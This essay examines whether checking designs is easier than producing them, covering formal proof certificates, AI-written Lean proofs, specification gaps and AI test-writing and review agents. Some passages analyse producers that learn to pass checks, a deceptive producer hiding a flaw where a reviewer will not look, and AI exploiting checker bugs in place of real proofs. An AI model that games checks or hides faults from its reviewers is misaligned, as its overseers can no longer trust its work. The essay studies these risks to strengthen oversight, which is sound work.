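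Much of the disagreement is about whether some flaws are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. Wentworth thinks that people would seldom notice such flaws, and that the lack of known examples is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Wentworth also cites jury trials as a sign that ordinary people cannot always follow a correct argument, though another commenter notes that juries can go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions.

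Christiano suggests looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, especially in fields where an experiment can show whether a flaw is real. A security expert who cannot explain a weakness can still demonstrate it by breaking into the system. Christiano looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide harmful behavior in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks fairly easy for laypeople to recognize once someone explained them. This supports Christiano's view, but contest entries are short, and a flaw that depends on a dozen distant parts of a large system could be much harder to explain.

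Wentworth returns to the argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, writing that most household goods have faults that buyers would pay to remove if they knew about them. Wentworth also describes a project with 100 workers and one expensive launch, which succeeds only if every worker does their part correctly. If the launch fails, a worker may never learn whether their part caused the failure.

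These examples show that checking can be hard, but not that producing a design is easier. A person who cannot spot the faults in a refrigerator would find it even harder to build a better one. As one commenter notes, some of the examples also lack a specification. Wentworth cannot say exactly what would make a refrigerator best for Wentworth's long-term values, so nobody could design one to meet that standard or check whether a design met it.

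One reply to Wentworth's original post suggests both that handling every input is harder than handling one and that noticing an important example is harder than confirming that it is important. Wentworth's argument depends mostly on the first claim, and Christiano's on the second.

### Producers that learn what passes

Wei accepts that some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. But preparation can make checking easier. A teacher with an answer key can mark a hard mathematics problem instantly, and a good set of tests can check thousands of programs that would be tedious to read.

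Wei derives "verifier's law" from this, which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The reasoning is that training can improve almost anything people can measure. An AI system makes many attempts, a check scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Wei concludes that AI will eventually solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

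Whether checking a design is easier than producing it depends on whether the check measures what people want. Wei writes that building a site like Instagram takes a team many years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A layperson can quickly see that photos load, but cannot quickly tell whether strangers can open private ones. Training against the layperson's check would reward a site that loads photos, whether or not it protects the private ones.

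Checkers usually learn how good a check is by trying it on ordinary mistakes. These have causes unrelated to the check, such as tiredness or a misread table, so a check that caught 98 percent of them last year will probably catch about 98 percent this year. But a faulty design is more likely to get through if its producer keeps revising it until it passes. Suppose every attempt is faulty and each has an independent 2 percent chance of passing. After 50 attempts, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one has passed. This can happen even if the producer doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because revising until the work passes selects for faults that the check cannot detect.

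Training strengthens this effect, since a system rewarded for undetected faults may learn to produce more of them. A commenter on Leike's earlier proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objects to outsourcing alignment research for this reason, arguing that selecting research that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer.

A producer that deliberately hides faults can do still more damage. Suppose a reviewer has time to read a tenth of a program closely and spots every bug in that part. If a careless author has scattered 20 bugs at random, the reviewer has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one, and finding one is a warning to look further. If a malicious author has hidden a single flaw at random, the chance of finding it is 10 percent, or zero if the author can predict which tenth the reviewer will read.

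Evidence that people can easily check one another's work therefore applies best to AI systems that make honest mistakes. It applies less well to systems rewarded in training for passing the same kind of check, and least well to a system that is trying to deceive its checkers.

### What makes a design cheap to check

Wei lists five features that make a task suitable for training AI: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, their results closely match the quality of the solution, and they can rank solutions from better to worse. Checking a design that people will rely on doesn't require all five. For example, a bridge inspector doesn't need to run many checks at once, and checks on a multiplier don't need to rank solutions because a multiplier is either correct or not.

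A short, precise specification probably does the most to make a design easier to check. One line is enough to state what a multiplier must do, but people may argue for years about what a pension reform is for.

Dividing a design into separate parts with simple connections also makes it easier to check. Each of the small queues described earlier has twenty possible situations, so ten queues that can affect one another have about ten trillion combined situations. If the designer can guarantee that each queue works correctly whatever the others do, engineers need to check only 200.

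Checking a small change to a trusted design takes less work than checking a completely new one, provided that engineers can tell which parts the change affects. Evidence from the producer can save even more work, just as being given the two prime factors of a 2,000-digit number saves the checker from having to find them. Restricting what producers may submit can also make checking easier. Many websites let visitors format comments with a few simple symbols instead of full web-page code, because it is much harder to tell whether arbitrary web code is harmless.

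When people can't reason their way to an answer, they need trials that are quick, safe and repeatable, and that show why a failure happened. Such trials are often possible with software, but not with a one-time launch by 100 workers.

Most of these features have drawbacks for the producer. Independent queues may take more chip space than queues that share memory, and a program that avoids complicated loops may run more slowly. A team with too few checkers may still be better off accepting the larger chip or the slower program.

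## Designs that come with their own proof

Producers know things about their designs that checkers would otherwise have to work out again, such as why a program can never overwrite another program's memory. If a producer writes that reasoning down in a form that a simple program can confirm, most of the work of checking moves to the producer. Such evidence is called a certificate, and one example is the two prime factors supplied with a 2,000-digit number. Nobody has to trust the producer, whether it is a person, a design tool or an AI system, because a bad certificate fails the check. People still have to trust the checking program and know what the certificate proves.

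### Certificates for answers

Suppose a program calculates the largest whole number that divides both 252 and 198, and outputs 18. Anyone can confirm that 18 divides both, but a larger number might divide them too. A certifying algorithm, as Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, define it, supplies a certificate with every output. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes one for this problem, which consists of two more numbers. Here they are 4 and −5, and the checker uses them as follows:

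1. It divides 252 and 198 by 18 and confirms that there is no remainder.
2. It calculates 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 and confirms that the result is 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The user has to trust this short argument and the checker's arithmetic, but not the program that found the numbers.

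Some questions have a certificate for "no" as well as for "yes". Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody sits with an enemy. If this is possible, a seating plan proves it. If it is impossible, an odd number of the guests can always be arranged in a ring so that each is an enemy of the next. The ring proves that no plan exists, because guests would have to alternate between the tables all the way around it, which is impossible with an odd number. Mehlhorn notes in *Certifying Algorithms* that a small change to the standard program makes it output either the plan or the ring.

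Mehlhorn and a colleague adopted certificates in 1995 as the design principle for LEDA, a large library of algorithms. The library's program for deciding whether a network can be drawn on paper without lines crossing had contained a bug that nobody noticed for two years. With certificates, a user learns of such a bug the first time it produces a wrong answer, but still doesn't get the right one.

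SAT solvers need certificates more than most programs do, because chip engineers rely on them when they report that a formula has no solution. Modern solvers are complicated, and a bug could make one report "no solution" when a solution exists. Many solvers therefore write a proof log, a list of facts that they deduced on the way to the answer. Suppose a formula has four conditions:

- x or y is true.
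- x is true or y is false.
- x is false or z is true.
- x is false or z is false.

The log needs only two lines. The first line is "x is true". To check it, a program sets x to false. The first condition then makes y true and the second makes y false, which is a contradiction, so x must be true. The second line is "contradiction". Since x is true, the third condition makes z true and the fourth makes z false, so the formula has no solution. The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it only follows forced consequences and never has to guess.

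The log can still be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to prove that if someone colors every whole number up to 7,825 red or blue, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² will share a color. Their proof took up 200 terabytes. Anyone who relies on such a proof has to trust the checker and the translation of the original question into a formula. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof may not answer the original question.

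### Certificates for programs

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee used certificates to make it safe to run a stranger's code. They tried the method on packet filters, small programs that users install inside an operating system to pick out certain network messages. A faulty or malicious filter could overwrite the system's memory. Their method, proof-carrying code, has four steps:

1. The operating system's makers publish a safety policy. For example, a filter may read only the message and write only to its own small area of memory.
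2. The filter's author writes the filter and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The operating system reads the filter and works out a logical formula whose truth would guarantee that the filter is safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula. The system then runs the filter at full speed, with no further safety checks.

Step 4 took one to three milliseconds per filter, and the system had to do it only once. If someone tampers with a filter on its way to the user, the system works out a new formula, and either the proof no longer fits or the altered filter is also safe. Users must trust the policy, the program that works out the formula, the proof checker and the description of how the processor carries out instructions. The proof shows that a filter is safe but not that it picks out the right messages, so even a filter that ignores every message can pass.

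A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a processor, can break a correct program. One remedy is to prove that the compiler translates every possible program correctly, but that takes years, and each change to the compiler needs more proof. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, in which a separate program tries to prove that each translation behaves like the original program. Chip engineers do much the same when they run an equivalence checker on the output of a synthesis tool.

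Translation validation lets people use a compiler without trusting it, but they still have to trust the validator and its descriptions of the source and target languages. When the validator can't find a proof, an engineer has to investigate or have the compiler produce a simpler translation, even though the original may be correct.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. Its specification requires only that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. The program must supply a certificate that the output meets this condition, which is a list of comparisons such as "2 is not larger than 5".

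The company gives the program the list 5, 2, 9, 2. The program returns an empty list and an empty certificate. The checker looks for neighboring numbers in the wrong order, finds none, and accepts the output. The program could pass every check by always returning an empty list, or by always returning 1, 2, 3.

The checker correctly accepts the proof, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The error is in the specification, which never mentions the input.

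The company therefore adds a second condition. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the last part, the program could return 2, 5, 9 and lose one of the 2s. The certificate now has to list the place in the input that each output number came from. For the correct output, 2, 2, 5, 9, it could be 2, 4, 1, 3, because the first 2 came from second place, the next from fourth place, and so on. The checker does three things:

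1. It confirms that the certificate contains each place from 1 to 4 exactly once.
2. It looks up each place in the input and confirms that the number there matches the output.
3. It confirms that the output is in order.

An empty output now fails at the first step, because its certificate lists no places.

Even this specification may not be what the company needs. Suppose the company later uses the program to sort customers by surname and wants those with the same surname to stay in order of joining. The certificate 4, 2, 1, 3 would also pass the check, although it swaps the two 2s. Swapping equal numbers makes no difference, but swapping two customers named Smith would put them in the wrong order. A checker cannot report that the specification lacks this condition, because only the company knows that it wants the customers kept in that order.

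### The cost of proof before AI

A certificate covers one output or one translation. Proving that a whole program meets its specification for every input used to take far more work than writing the program. The best-known measurement comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what a computer's other programs may do.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and had taken 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof had taken about 20 person-years and ran to some 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. About nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The other 11 were specific to seL4, which is five times what it took to design and write the kernel. The team expected the proof for a second kernel of the same kind to take about six person-years.

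This work found faults that tests had missed. Testing had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

In the 2009 proof, the team assumed that the compiler was correct, that the hardware worked as described, and that there were no errors in about 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, or the code that manages the processor's caches. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the need to trust the compiler by using translation validation to show that the compiled kernel behaved like the C code.

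Few companies could justify five hours of proof for every hour of design. Those that did so mostly made products in which a single missed bug could be disastrous, or circuits that millions of people would use, such as Intel's arithmetic units.

### The cost of proof with AI

AI has reduced the work of proof most clearly in mathematics. Mathematicians write computer-checkable proofs in languages such as Lean. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proofs. People used to translate proofs into these languages by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how AI took over that work. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. used AI to translate a proof of the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. A year later, AI could translate much longer proofs.

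| Proof | Translated by | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack balls | People | 500,000 | About 20 work-years |
| Much of a topology textbook (January 2026) | AI | 130,000 | Two weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (September 2026) | AI | 13 million | 11 days |

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic, which had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, could do the same work in 30 hours by November 9. The figure for the Kepler conjecture measures labor, while the others measure elapsed time, in some cases with many AI agents working at once. Line counts are also a poor guide to difficulty. Math Inc. generated about 500,000 lines for a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, later pruned to about 200,000. But even with generous allowances for computing costs, the saving in human work is enormous.

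Long proofs also take work to check. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof, his own machine ran out of memory. He had to borrow one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory before he could confirm that the proof compiled, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on his blog.

Translating old proofs has exposed mistakes in them. In the autumn of 2026, the startup Axiom Math used AI to translate the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

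In software, the evidence comes from individual projects rather than measured costs. One is the five-week processor project described earlier. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes another. Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a proof checker with a proof that it would never accept a false statement. A project to verify another checker had already been running for several years. Breitner described a first version to the AI system Claude on July 30, 2026, but abandoned that version after a few weeks because it was too slow. By November 20, Breitner's verified checker, con-leche, was ready to check one of the largest proofs in mathematics. This suggests that a verified program of moderate size can now take one person months rather than a team years, though a proof checker has an unusually precise specification.

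### Checking a proof that nobody has read

The proof con-leche checked was of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge published the AI-written proof in November 2026. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it consists of 175,187 Lean files and takes up 61.6 gigabytes when exported for checking. Con-leche accepted all of it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Nanoda, an independently written checker, took just under 28 minutes on 80.

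The statement of the theorem, by contrast, takes two lines. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the negative even numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. A reader must also know Lean's definition of the zeta function, which is part of Mathlib, a library of mathematics that many people have examined and used. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but in Lean every function needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies an arbitrary one and the statement excludes that point.

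A program called Comparator takes a statement that someone has written separately, using only Mathlib, and confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. Readers therefore do not have to search the 175,187 files to make sure that the proof is not of something easier. Sutherland ran an independent version of this comparison, which succeeded, and also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions that Lean users normally accept. A proof that added its own axioms could assume what it was supposed to prove.

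A certificate can also establish a result whose proof experts find almost unreadable. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture among hundreds of other results. Roughly, the conjecture is that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026). The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". Moshkovitz and others will have to understand the proof to use its ideas, but they can already rely on the theorem, provided that the Lean statement correctly expresses the conjecture.

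That last condition takes human work. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Buzzard, who had no reason to expect failures, wrote on Xena that people had still not checked this systematically. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have been misled.

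A mistake can make a statement too strong or too weak. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon discover the mistake because nobody could prove the statement.

A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, like the specification that let the sorting program return an empty list. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote one for Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the primes to add up exactly to the target, the statement used Lean's subtraction, which gives 0 when a larger natural number is subtracted from a smaller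 one. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upward, including 20. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof because the statement as written was true.

How much people must read to check a formal statement varies widely. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in two lines using a trusted library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions, which an AI system wrote. That is much less to read than the proof's tens of thousands of pages, but it requires experts, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

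The checkers can contain bugs too. Breitner describes a burst of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner had not seen one do so unless somebody asked it to. The Lean Language Reference chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* still classes unreviewed AI proofs with malicious ones and recommends Comparator for them. Using several independently written checkers reduces the risk, since a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each. A verified checker such as con-leche reduces it further.

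### Hardware built in proved steps

Proof can also guide circuit design from the start. In stepwise refinement, a designer begins with a specification and turns it into a working design through small changes, proving at each step that the new version still meets every requirement of the old one. The finished design therefore meets the original specification and is called "correct by construction". Engineers have known the method for decades but have seldom used it for hardware because it requires so many decisions and proofs.

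Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, give the decisions to a language model. Their example is a circuit that finds the largest common divisor of two positive numbers, which it holds in registers a and b. The specification, which they call a contract, requires that the largest common divisor of a and b never changes. The work then goes roughly as follows:

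1. The model proposes treating the circuit as a single process that repeats every clock cycle. Dafny, a program that checks proofs about code, confirms that the contract holds at the start. By induction, it is then enough to prove that each cycle preserves it.
2. The model proposes three cases: a is larger than b, b is larger than a, or they are equal. Dafny confirms that these cover everything.
3. For the first case, the model proposes replacing a with a − b. Dafny confirms that this leaves the largest common divisor unchanged. The second case works the same way, with b − a.
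4. In the third case the circuit does nothing, because both registers already hold the answer.

The registers start at 252 and 198, change to 54 and 198, and both hold 18 after five more subtractions. The model only answers questions. A separate program edits the design, making each change only if Dafny accepts the proof. When the model makes a bad proposal, Dafny often returns a counterexample, and the program goes back and tries another proposal.

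The contract has a gap similar to the one in the sorting specification. A circuit that never changed a or b would preserve their largest common divisor but never find it. Li and colleagues left progress out of the contract to keep the example short and handled it separately by proving that a + b decreases in every cycle until the two registers are equal.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 210 small design problems and judged the results with each benchmark's own tests. With one AI model, the proved designs passed on 202 problems. A rival system that wrote its own tests passed on 203, and the same model with no help passed on 198. The proofs did not improve the pass rate much, but they cover inputs that the tests omit. They cite an earlier finding that, among AI-written designs that passed every test in one benchmark, 44.2 percent failed formal verification. Dafny's solver took only 4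 to 13 percent of the combined running time of solver and model.

The benchmarks contained nine further problems in which the written instructions specified one behavior and the tests checked for another. Two rival systems had access to the tests and passed between four and eight of the nine, which was possible only by violating the instructions. The proved designs passed none, because their contracts came from the instructions and a proof shows only that a design meets its contract, not that the contract is right. When Li and colleagues rewrote the instructions to agree with the tests, their system passed six.

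These are small circuits. The method cannot yet handle a design with several clocks unless someone first divides it into parts with one clock each. The two-queue bug described earlier would be outside its scope because it arose between independent clocks.

### Has the bottleneck only moved?

The main objection to all these methods is that they move the bottleneck instead of removing it. People no longer have to check the design, but they have to write the specification, make sure it matches what they want, and describe the physical world the design will work in. Li and colleagues accept that engineers must still confirm that each contract captures the requirements.

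A specification is much shorter than a design in cases like the Riemann hypothesis and multipliers, but less so for many practical systems. The most abstract specification of the seL4 kernel took about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. Reading it is probably easier than checking the code, because it leaves out many details of how the kernel works, but it still takes an expert.

Reuse is a more convincing answer. The safety policy for packet filters works for any number of filters, and a good specification for sorting would work for every sorting program. Spending months on such a specification is worthwhile, because AI can then produce thousands of designs without anyone having to write another. Reuse helps less when each product does something new. Chip specifications also tend to change during a project, and each change can make an old proof useless. AI can help here too,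 by redoing in hours or days a proof that might once have taken a team months.

People can also test a specification before they rely on it. An engineer who tried to satisfy the sorting specification with a useless program would soon think of one that returns an empty list. Li and colleagues had their system produce five different designs for each of eight ambiguous problems. For every problem, at least two designs met the contract but behaved differently, which showed the engineers where the instructions were unclear. People can also prove that a specification has the consequences they expect. The seL4 team later proved that its specification prevents programs from changing data they have no right to change. Buzzard considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the classification of finite simple groups is stated correctly, since a wrong list of groups would probably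 have made the theorem false.

None of these tests can reveal a requirement that nobody thought of, and they help even less with the physical world. By 2013 the seL4 team had proved that the kernel could keep one program's data secret from another, but the proof did not model how long operations take. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that extract secrets from many processors by measuring tiny differences in timing. The proof was valid, but it could not rule out such attacks because its model omitted timing. Similarly, a proof about a chip's RTL does not cover electrical faults that appear only in the manufactured chip. Proving that an AI system's plans are safe, as some have proposed, would also require models of human behavior.

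Engineers can reduce this risk by adding safety margins and by measuring whether real hardware fits the model. A proof makes those measurements more useful because it lists the assumptions that matter. After a proof like seL4's, a team looking for remaining faults can concentrate on the start-up code, the caches and the processor instead of searching all 8,700 lines of C again.

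## Using AI to check what AI produces

Most designs still come without a proof, often because nobody has written a specification precise enough to prove anything about them. If AI systems produce such designs faster than people can check them, a natural response is to have AI do the checking as well. A team can do this in three ways:

- An AI agent runs an established tool, such as an equivalence checker, and the tool gives the verdict.
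- AI writes tests or assertions, and a simulator or model checker runs them.
- AI reads the design and gives the verdict itself, as a human reviewer would.

When an established tool checks a design, people have to trust both the tool and the way the agent used it. An agent could compare a multiplier's gates with an old version of the RTL, or tell a model checker to assume that a read and a write never arrive together. But an engineer can inspect the agent's settings and rerun the tool. Downing (2026) writes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the new agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens "all answer to older tools".

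When AI writes the tests, people also have to trust the expected results. A correct multiplier will fail in simulation if the test expects 6 × 7 to be 48. Rerunning the test won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to compare the test with the specification.

When an AI judges a design, people can verify any specific fault it reports. If it reports none, they can rely only on its past record, which may not predict how well it judges a new kind of design.

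### How many chip teams use AI

Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 percent of participants in Siemens EDA's 2026 survey said they used AI in verification beyond evaluations and pilot projects. Only 9.0 percent called it broadly integrated across their verification work. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimization methods as AI, so the 82.8 percent figure does not measure how many teams use language models.

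The leading uses of AI were finding the causes of failures, writing tests and analyzing coverage. Finding causes requires the least trust, because a wrong guess about why a test failed wastes an engineer's time but doesn't get a faulty chip approved. The main obstacles, which did not include cost, were connecting AI to existing tools, getting suitable data, and trusting or understanding its output.

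### Agents that write tests

Goli, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDV*, describe an agent that writes tests for a circuit block. It starts with the block's RTL, its written specification and a list of the registers that software can read or change. It then works as follows:

1. Ordinary software uses the register list to build a model that predicts what each register should contain after every read and write.
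2. A language model plans the tests, usually 10 to 20 of them, and writes each one.
3. The system tries each test in a simulator. If the test program crashes, the language model gets the error message and one chance to fix it. If a register's value differs from the prediction, the system records a possible bug.
4. The simulator measures coverage, and the language model writes more tests for the parts of the block that have not yet run. This continues for up to five rounds.

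The register predictions come from the design documents, so the language model cannot corrupt them by inventing a value. This protection doesn't extend to anything else the block does.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tests had an average pass rate of 80.9 percent across nine designs. Goli and colleagues ran them on RTL that they took to be free of bugs, so a pass means only that a test did not raise a false alarm. The other 19 percent or so of the tests would have rejected a sound design. The pass rate does not measure the share of bugs the tests would catch, since a test that checked nothing would always pass.

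The tests ran 74.5 percent of the lines of code and took 88.4 percent of the branches. They did worst on encryption, where they took 93 percent of the branches in one block but ran only 37 percent of its lines. To encrypt, a test must load a key, load a message, start the circuit, wait and read the result. Tests that access registers one at a time seldom complete this sequence.

*UCAgent* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides verification into 31 stages, from listing a block's functions to analyzing its bugs. A program checks the result of each stage and returns it to the language model with error messages until it passes. The model must also label each function in the specification and reuse the label in the tests, so the program can detect functions without tests and tests for functions that don't exist. In a trial without these labels, a model added a scenario that made no sense for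 the block.

This system found three previously unknown bugs in an arithmetic circuit that nobody had verified. All three involved special values in low-precision formats. Finding these bugs is better evidence of the system's usefulness than any coverage score. But it needed engineers' help to finish the largest design, which had 155,408 lines.

Wang and colleagues also used three language models to test a circuit that divides whole numbers. With each model, the tests ran more than 97 percent of the code and covered every situation the model had listed. Yet one model repeatedly gave the wrong expected result for −2³¹ divided by −1. The true answer, 2³¹, is one too large for the circuit's 32-bit format, so the specification defines a special result for this case. The model's test would therefore fail a correct divider and pass one with the same mistake.

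Another weakness of the functional coverage scores is that each model wrote its own list of situations. GPT-5 listed 73 per design on average and covered all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 137, so a perfect score on its list would mean more.

### Assertions fitted to the existing design

AI can also write assertions by reading the RTL instead of the specification. *Will AI mess my RTL?* (Homs, Palomar and colleagues, 2026) describes SVApshot, a tool that does this to protect a working design from later mistakes. A language model writes assertions about how the RTL behaves, and a formal verification tool tries to prove them. If an assertion fails, the model gets up to five attempts to rewrite it. The proved assertions form a snapshot of the block's behavior. When someone changes the block, engineers check these assertions again to see which behavior has changed.

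The method assumes that the original RTL is correct. Suppose the language model reads the faulty four-slot queue described earlier and correctly asserts that a full queue stays full when a read and a write arrive together. The faulty code breaks this assertion, so SVApshot would treat the assertion as the mistake. The language model might replace it with "a full queue rejects every write", which the verification tool can prove. Later checks against the snapshot would then miss the fault and raise an alarm if somebody fixed it.

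Such assertions can still catch unintended changes. Homs and colleagues put a timing error into one block, and the snapshot caught it. When they asked an AI agent to reorganize another block without changing its behavior, the agent mixed up two of the block's states, and an assertion failed. Two successes are too few to estimate a detection rate. Coverage ranged from 39 to 100 percent with the one language model they tried on all 14 blocks, so snapshots with low coverage could miss many changes.

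An equivalence checker would also have caught both errors, since it detects any difference in behavior. A snapshot is more useful when engineers want to change one behavior and keep the rest, because it shows which assertions no longer hold.

In their October 2026 survey of the field, Zheng and colleagues warn that tests, assertions and proofs, like AI repairs, are not necessarily correct just because a tool accepts them. They find language models most useful for interpreting documents, coordinating tools and searching, while simulators and solvers supply the evidence.

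### When two checkers miss the same fault

A second checker could notice a wrong expected result, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Two checkers are independent if learning that one missed a fault doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too.

Suppose each checker misses a share m of the faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The share of faults that both miss is:

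m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each checker misses 10 percent, m is 0.1.

| Correlation | Share both miss | Out of 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

The first checker misses 100 of the 1,000 faults. An independent second checker would catch 90 of those, but if the two checkers' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the second would catch only 45.

Two checkers that work separately can still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose one fault in five is hard to see, and each checker misses half of the hard faults and none of the others. Each then misses 10 percent of all faults. A quarter of the hard faults will get past both checkers, which is 5 percent of all faults, rather than the 1 percent given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

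In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic experiment on this problem. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and comparing the outputs. The method works best when the versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defense calculation. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they trusted.

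Six of the students' programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as if the programs had failed independently. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

That factor of ten comes from one small problem and may not apply elsewhere. A second version was still useful, since most failures affected only one program at a time. But the experiment shows that people who work separately can still fail together, so a team can't assume that two checkers' errors are independent just because the checkers never communicated.

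AI systems may have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Running one model many times helps with random mistakes, but if the model can never recognize 5 percent of faults, a hundred runs will still miss them.

### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Some of the best evidence on how much AI checkers overlap comes from peer review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and they could read each paper's supplementary files and code as well as its text.

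Kim and colleagues compared each criticism with every criticism by the other reviewers of the same paper. Two criticisms matched if they were the same objection to the same part of the paper. The match rate was 20.9 percent when both criticisms came from AI reviewers, 3.4 percent when both came from people, and 5.1 percent when one came from each. A language model judged the matches, and Kim and colleagues corrected the rates for its error rate.

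The sixfold gap probably exaggerates how much more AI reviewers agree with each other than human reviewers do. The AI reviewers made about four criticisms each and the human reviewers about nine, and longer lists create more pairs of criticisms that don't match. Multiplying each match rate by the list length gives a rough number of matches per criticism, about 0.9 between two AI reviewers and 0.3 between two people, which is still a threefold gap.

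The overlap among AI reviewers limits what a panel of them can add. On average, one AI reviewer raised 26.9 percent of the points that a human reviewer raised. Three AI reviewers would together raise about 61 percent if they missed points independently, but they raised 46.3 percent. Some of the human points may have been too specialized or personal for any of the three to raise.

AI reviewers also found problems that people had missed. About a quarter of their criticisms had no match in any human review, and the scientists judged 81.8 percent of those correct. Some came from reading the submitted code, which one scientist said would take too long to do regularly.

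The AI reviewers' criticisms were correct between 82 and 86 percent of the time, compared with 92.3 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. One AI reviewer criticized an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias, although the study described its correction in detail. But 60.0 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2 percent for the best human reviewer.

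The AAAI conference, a large meeting of AI researchers, tried AI review in late 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main review process in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

In a survey, authors and reviewers called the AI reviews useful in 53.9 percent of responses and disagreed in 20.2 percent. Among reviewers and the senior researchers who oversaw them, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

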